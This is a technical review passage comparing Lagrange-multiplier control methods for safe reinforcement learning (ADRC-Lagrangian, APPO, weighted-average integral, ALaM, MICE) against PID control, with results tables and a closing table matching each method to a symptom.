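Nobody knows these constants for a neural network policy, so the algorithm estimates L_1 and L_2 during training. For L_1, it divides the change in the cost's acceleration by the change in the cost, and keeps the largest ratio seen so far. Noise can easily make this ratio very large. For example, four successive costs of 30, 34, 29 and 29.5 give an L_1 of 29, mainly because the last two costs differ by only 0.5.

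With the default k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, the bound then requires ω to be above 2,890. That would make K_P about 29 and K_I about 289, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for the PID baseline. The estimate is a running maximum, so it can never come down. Smoothing the costs would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

This follows from applying the formulas literally. The paper doesn't tabulate the values of ω from its runs, so it's hard to tell how large the gains became. The convergence proof also assumes that outside disturbances settle to a constant, and it leaves out the floor at zero. In practice, the bound sets the gains automatically, but without the guarantee that holds in the model.

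A noise test gives some reason for concern. With TRPO on the Swimmer task, average return during training fell from 35.7 to 12.4 as injected noise rose from 0 to 10. The ADRC paper calls the method robust because violations mostly stayed below those of PID control, but it compares all the noisy runs with a PID run without added noise.

### ADRC and PID control on 48 training set-ups

The main experiments combined three robots (Ant, Car and Racecar), four tasks and four base algorithms, with five seeds each and a limit of 25. The PID controller used OmniSafe's default gains throughout. The ADRC gains k_ap and k_ad were also the same on every task, although ω could adapt.

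The averages below come from the results for the 12 robot and task combinations. The violation rate is the share of training episodes with a cost above the limit.

| Base algorithm | Combinations where ADRC had the lower violation rate | Violation rate, PID | Violation rate, ADRC | Average cost, PID | Average cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12 of 12 | 48% | 30% | 36.5 | 22.4 |
| TRPO | 11, with one tie | 36% | 25% | 22.7 | 17.0 |
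| DDPG | 7 | 42% | 41% | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| TD3 | 9, with one tie | 47% | 39% | 29.4 | 23.1 |

ADRC has a clear advantage with PPO and TRPO. With the off-policy algorithms DDPG and TD3, PID control had a lower violation rate than ADRC in seven cases. With PPO, integral-only control also averaged a 48% violation rate, so the default PID gains barely reduced the frequency of violations.

Most of the paper shows returns only as curves, but it gives numbers for Hopper, and they are mixed. With TRPO, ADRC cut the average training cost from 24.4 to 12.0, but training return fell from 1,448 to 1,081. A cost of 12 is less than half the limit, so part of the safety gain came from extra caution. ADRC's final policies had a higher return than those from PID control (1,384 against 1,038) and a lower cost.

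An ablation helps separate the effects of the two new components. With the moving target and the PID baseline's gains, the violation rate on RacecarGoal with PPO fell from 79% to 65%. With the adaptive gain and the target fixed at d, it fell to 54%. The complete method reached 33%. The fixed-target version is itself a PID controller with different, changing gains. It also beat the default PID controller in the other three combinations tested, which suggests that the default gains were a poor choice for these tasks.

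The paper varies one PID gain, K_D, with PPO, but does not vary K_P or K_I in the same way. Raising K_D from 0.01 to 1 on CarPush lowered the violation rate from 67% to 51%, but average cost hardly changed. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 35 to 121. The lower gain is unlikely to have caused that increase, because a K_D of 0.01 already contributes very little to λ. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation.

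### Where the headline reductions come from

The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation magnitude and 67% in average cost, but doesn't name the baseline. All three figures match results from the sensitivity test mentioned in the discussion of tuning, which used PPO on RacecarGoal with k_ap at 0.01 instead of the default 0.1. The baseline in that test is PID control with default gains.

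Elsewhere, the paper reports the same ADRC results under TRPO on CarPush, where PID control did much better. The table shows what the reductions would be in each case, and ADRC's results on RacecarGoal with its default gains and five seeds.

| Reduction relative to PID | As PPO on RacecarGoal | As TRPO on CarPush | Default ADRC gains, PPO on RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 74% | 47% | 35% |
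| Violation magnitude | 89.5% | 48% | 55% |
| Average cost | 67% | 30% | 39% |

The last column is the fairest summary of this task, because it uses the settings that a new user would start with.

The labels also conflict for certain DDPG and TD3 results, which the main text lists as CarPush and the appendix lists as CarGoal, with the PID and integral-only rows swapped. These mistakes make individual percentages unreliable, but they don't overturn a pattern that holds across nearly all the PPO and TRPO runs.

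ADRC is worth trying when there is no time to tune gains for each task, particularly with PPO or TRPO. It adds only about 2% to computing time. Anyone who tries it should log ω and consider capping it.

### A penalty that responds within each policy update

A PID controller holds λ fixed while PPO makes several passes over a batch. If the policy overcorrects during those passes, λ can't decrease until the next batch. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji et al., 2023) avoids this delay by adding a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective.

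The APPO method gives cost a weight of (λ + σΔ)₊, where σ is the penalty factor. This has the same form as a proportional term, but APPO re-estimates Δ as the policy changes within the batch. The penalty also starts before cost reaches the limit d. With λ = 2 and σ = 0.1, it starts once cost is less than 20 below d. The benefit depends on how well episodes from the old policy predict the new policy's cost, and APPO uses PPO's clipping to keep the two policies close.

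After each policy update, the multiplier becomes (λ + σΔ)₊. As printed, σ serves as both K_P and K_I in this rule. But Dai and colleagues also refer to a separate learning rate for the multiplier, so the version they ran may allow the two gains to differ.

APPO raises σ by a constant factor whenever the size of the violation exceeds 1/σ. That threshold shrinks as σ grows, which could be a problem with noisy costs. At σ = 1, any measured violation above 1 triggers another increase, and ordinary sampling noise would often be larger than that. A cap on σ would prevent the penalty from becoming too steep for stable training.

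The paper compares APPO directly with CPPO-PID and an integral-only method, PDO. Each cell gives return, with cost in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Integral-only | CPPO-PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 103.12 | 997.5 (80.9) | 1,038.6 (100.8) | 1,062.9 (102.2) |
| Humanoid Run | 20.14 | 4,953.5 (13.7) | 4,989.8 (16.6) | 4,989.2 (18.8) |
| Ball Circle | 3 | 727.6 (2.7) | 761.1 (2.6) | 768.1 (2.3) |
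| Car Circle | 3 | 1,239.5 (1.8) | 1,204.8 (2.1) | 1,262.9 (2.1) |
| Point Goal | 25 | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) | 23.6 (24.3) |
| Car Goal | 25 | 28.1 (20.2) | 15.5 (24.2) | 28.1 (18.5) |
| Point Button | 25 | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) | 8.6 (20.4) |
| Car Button | 25 | 1.8 (23.9) | 1.0 (20.7) | 2.2 (23.9) |

APPO and CPPO-PID earned rewards within 5% of each other on the Run and Circle tasks. On the two Goal tasks, APPO earned about twice as much reward as CPPO-PID, a difference well outside the confidence intervals. On the Button tasks, the intervals overlap, so the gap is less certain.

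Dai and colleagues call PID's three hyperparameters sensitive and slow to tune, but they don't explain how they chose them for their comparison. CPPO-PID's low returns on Goal and Button fit the earlier evidence that the integral term is too fast for navigation. Belouadah and colleagues later found a similar gap between APPO and CPPO-PID, which makes the original gap more credible. Jiaming Ji helped develop both APPO and ADRC-Lagrangian, so the case for these two alternatives comes partly from the same people.

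APPO is the better choice when the cost swings quickly between batches and you can change the policy's loss function. Otherwise, PID control is better because it is easier to add to existing code.

### Early violations that inflate the integral

The weighted-average integral in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* keeps early violations from building up a huge λ, but it can leave a permanent violation, as explained in the discussion of tuning. The paper's pseudocode has a different problem. It updates the integral I by w(Δ − I)₊, which is never negative, so the integral can never fall.

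Suppose early violations have raised I to 50 and K_I is 0.05, so the integral term stays at 2.5. If the task needs λ = 1, the proportional term must contribute −1.5, and with K_P = 0.1 the cost settles 15 below the limit. The equation in the text lacks the floor that keeps the integral term from falling, so the choice between the two versions determines whether the agent ends up too risky or too cautious.

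The direct evidence is one plot for CarGoal1, in which the weighted-average version met the limit, ordinary PID control violated it often, and proportional control alone earned little reward. One plot is too little evidence to justify replacing the ordinary integral instead of capping it.

### A separate multiplier for each state

All the methods so far use the same λ in every state, so a driving policy can meet its average limit by going too cautiously on an empty road and too fast near a wall. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* requires safety in every state and trains a neural network to output a multiplier λ(x) for each state x.

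Ordinary gradient ascent works badly here. Changing the network's weights to raise the penalty near a wall also changes it in similar states that may be perfectly safe. Later updates can then erase the penalty in states that are still dangerous. The method, ALaM, first calculates the value that each multiplier should have:

λ_target(x) = (λ(x) + ρF(x))₊

F(x) is positive if the policy, starting from x, will eventually violate the constraint, and ρ is a penalty factor. The network learns these targets by regression. A quadratic penalty in the policy's objective provides the damping.

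If F is the expected future cost, it is never negative, so the targets can rise but never fall. Other choices of F, such as the functions used in reachability analysis, become negative in safe states, so the penalty can decrease.

The researchers combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and report better safety, higher returns and steadier training than existing methods. They criticise PID control for its extra hyperparameters and lack of theoretical guarantees. The second criticism is weaker now that Centorrino and colleagues, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, have published convergence proofs, though these apply to simpler problems than training a deep network.

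ALaM handles a stricter constraint than a limit on average cost, and its theory assumes a deterministic environment. ALaM makes sense when a single violation in a particular state is unacceptable. If the requirement is only an average cost limit of 25 per episode, its multiplier network adds a lot of complexity for little benefit.

### When the critic underestimates cost

Steady control of λ doesn't help much if the agent misjudges which actions are costly. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 real episodes. The critics in both Constrained Policy Optimization and a PID Lagrangian consistently underestimated this cost.

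They attribute this to a selection effect. When the policy looks for actions with low predicted cost, it tends to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated by chance. Dangerous states with high rewards then look safe, and the agent keeps returning to them.

A PID controller can partly compensate for critic error because it calculates λ from measured episode costs. If the critic's cost estimates were all 80% of the true values, the integral term would eventually settle at a λ 25% higher, with the same effect on the policy. But no single λ can correct a critic that is accurate in most places and wrong near hazards.

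Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, corrects the critic with a memory of unsafe states the agent has recently visited. States similar to those in memory receive an additional "intrinsic" cost, which raises the critic's estimate for them. The algorithm adjusts the size of this cost to avoid excessive caution. MICE-PIDLag is the version with a PID-updated multiplier.

The MICE paper reports far fewer violations than the baselines, with similar returns. MICE changes the critic and PID control changes λ, so they address separate problems and can be used together. MICE is most relevant when λ is steady but the agent keeps repeating the same high-cost mistakes. Comparing the critic's predictions with real episode costs is an easy first test.

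### Matching the method to the symptom

For slow swings in cost and λ, increasing K_P is the easiest remedy and the one with the best evidence in reinforcement learning. The alternatives are more useful when changing the gains can't fix the problem or when tuning is impractical.

| Symptom | Method | Added cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing slowly | PI control with smoothing, including νPI | K_P and a smoothing coefficient to choose | Good for K_P in the 2020 Safety Gym sweeps; νPI's own tests are outside reinforcement learning |
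| Default gains fail and there is no time to tune each task | ADRC-Lagrangian | Two gains, a tightening speed and noisy online estimates | Moderate for PPO and TRPO against default PID gains; weak for DDPG and TD3 |
| The policy overcorrects within a batch | APPO | A new policy loss and a growing penalty factor | Moderate; two groups found higher returns on navigation, but neither tested this symptom separately |
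| Early violations inflate the integral | Weighted-average integral | One weight, and possibly a permanent error | Very weak; one plot on one task |
| Average cost is acceptable but particular states are unsafe | ALaM | A multiplier network and a stricter constraint | Limited to tests by its developers |
| λ is steady but the critic underestimates cost near hazards | MICE-PIDLag | A memory of unsafe states and an extra cost signal | Direct measurements of the bias; tests of the remedy come from its developers |
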